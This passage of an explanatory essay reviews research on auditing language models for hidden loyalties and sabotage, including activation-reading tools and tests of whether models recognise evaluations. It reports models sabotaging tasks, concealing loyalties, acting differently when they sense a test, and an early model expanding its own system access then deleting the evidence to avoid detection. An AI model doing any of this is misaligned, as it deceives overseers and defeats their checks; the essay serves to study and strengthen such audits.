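Bowman was probably not guessing, since tossing a coin for each of the five models would have got all five right only one time in 32. But five models are too few to show how reliable the audit is. A method that caught only half of such sabotaging models would still catch all three one time in eight, and a method that wrongly flagged 30 percent of benign models would clear both benign ones about half the time. The result also depends on one experienced auditor, who worked for the company whose methods he was testing.

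The greater limitation is that the saboteurs did not hide their sabotage. It was sometimes blatant, and it also appeared in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to see it. If a model did slightly worse work in ways that looked like honest mistakes, no single conversation would reveal the sabotage. Auditors would have to compare the model's average performance over many tasks, and Anthropic's researchers had not seen their automated auditors do this well.

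These models also did not serve anyone outside Anthropic. The test is good evidence that Anthropic's audit can catch clumsy sabotage, but much weaker evidence that it can catch a model with a concealed loyalty.

### Narrow loyalties and training data

Narrow loyalties, which affect a model's behaviour only in particular circumstances, are harder to find by questioning the model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that questioning mostly missed them, though it did somewhat better when auditors knew who the principal was. The paper also reports that monitoring the training data helped.

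This supports testing for each likely principal in turn. It also means that a customer who can only question a finished model is less able to detect a hidden loyalty than the developer is. A navy buying a model might therefore ask the developer to let an independent auditor examine the training data. That would not help much if an executive who could decide what the auditor saw had planted the loyalty.

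### Turning internal activity into text

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool that translates a model's activations into ordinary English. Anthropic has used it in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. It works with three copies of the same model:

1. The first copy reads a text, and the researchers record its activation at one point.
2. The second copy receives that activation and writes a description of it.
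3. The third copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the original list of numbers.

Training rewards the second copy for descriptions that let the third rebuild the activation accurately. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, score the result like this:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations ÷ average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

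A score of 0 means the descriptions are no more useful than guessing the mean, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The tested versions scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written "rabbit", the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations and used the difference to alter the model's activity. About half the attempts failed, but the rest changed the rhyme as intended, which is good evidence that the description had picked up something the model was using.

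Anthropic also gave the tool to an automated auditor investigating a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. The auditor found the motivation in 12 to 15 percent of its attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3 percent when it had other tools but no descriptions.

The tool may be more useful when a developer has an earlier version of the model for comparison. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) described in words how the activations of an original model differed from those of a version trained to conceal a secret word. For most of the models tested, the descriptions revealed the word. A developer might use the same comparison on a model that someone had tampered with after it passed its checks, but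 a loyalty is much harder to summarise than a single word.

### Models that recognise a test

A secretly loyal model can behave like an honest one when it recognises a test, so auditors need to know whether a model can tell their tests from real work.

Anthropic found that its models sometimes write that they suspect a test. Descriptions of the models' internal activations suggest that the models recognise tests more often than their written output shows. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, 16 percent of the descriptions showed signs of recognition, although Claude never mentioned it. The figure was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and under 1 percent in real conversations with users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

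Anthropic also examined a blackmail test like the one Graves describes. When Claude chose not to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down, the descriptions included remarks such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Its good behaviour in that test is therefore weak evidence of what it would do with a real engineer. But an honest model may also recognise a test and behave as it would anyway, so recognising one is not in itself a sign of disloyalty.

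Nobody can check these figures directly, because there is no independent record of what the model recognised. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether the figures changed as expected. Signs of recognition were more common in tests than in real use, and became less common when the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that these results show some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use.

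That state might still be something simpler than a suspicion of being tested. Tests often contain tidy plots and unlikely coincidences, and the model might detect the artificial style without concluding anything from it. The difference between 26 percent and under 1 percent is large enough to take seriously, but an auditor shouldn't treat 26 percent as a measure of how often the model recognized that it was being tested.

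### How far the readings can be trusted

The descriptions often contain false details. In the carrot example, one quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims usually fit the theme of the text. If a text mentions a royal dynasty, for instance, the description may name a king of that dynasty whom the text doesn't mention. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words are more likely to be true. Anthropic's auditors therefore look for themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

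Much of this weakness comes from the training method. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the method does not penalise false additions to a description as long as the third copy can still rebuild the activation.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the effect on one publicly released version, using the tool's own third copy as a stand-in for a human reader. The copy matched descriptions to the right activations in all 320 comparisons with descriptions from other conversations. But it picked a true description over a fluent rival containing one false claim only 60.2 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. With only 35 comparisons, that result could easily be chance. The paper is a draft by a single author about a single tool, so the work needs repeating. If the result holds up, a description could correctly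 identify suppliers as the topic of the navy model's activations but get wrong the detail an investigator needs, which is the supplier the model favoured.

Some of these faults can be reduced. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rewarded true claims and penalised false ones during a short final stage of training, and the descriptions became substantially more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also found that longer training can make a tool worse for some auditing tasks even while its reconstruction score improves, so a developer can't use that score to choose the version that will be best at finding a loyalty.

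Reading activations may also not settle some questions, such as whether the navy's model would have chosen differently if the winning bid had come from another supplier. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which several tools for reading activations, including this one, were no better than the conversation alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. An investigator can test the navy's model more simply by changing the supplier's name and running it again.

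Another limit is the amount of computation the tool needs. It generates hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation it describes, so Anthropic considers it impractical for reading every part of a long conversation or for monitoring a model throughout its training.

### Whether written reasoning is still a reliable guide

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and auditors can read it much more easily than activations. In its 2026 statements, Anthropic treated this reasoning as useful but incomplete evidence. In May the company said that it could not be confident a model was behaving naturally in a test just because its reasoning mentioned no suspicion of being tested. While training Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's researchers found cases where descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it was reasoning about how it would be graded, although neither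 the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself greater access to a computer system and then removed the evidence. Descriptions of its activations presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

Bazzani and Mossing, who works at Anthropic, also write that auditors "cannot always rely on" written reasoning to find out why a model made a mistake. These are one developer's findings about its own models, and they rest partly on a tool whose output includes made-up details.

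Written reasoning can still incriminate a model, as it did with Anthropic's saboteurs, but a lack of incriminating reasoning is much weaker evidence that a model is loyal. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of having a secret loyalty, and a disloyal model would reveal this in its reasoning in 30 percent of audits. If a loyal model never writes anything incriminating, a clean audit lowers the chance of a secret loyalty only to about 15 percent.

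Graves compares a model's written reasoning to polygraphs and interviews, which a person can learn to manipulate, and argues that monitoring works only as long as the person being monitored can't fake the results. Activation descriptions are harder to fake because the model doesn't write them. But if a developer trained a model until its descriptions looked innocent, the model might only learn to produce activations that the tool describes as innocent, and the developer would then lose that check too.
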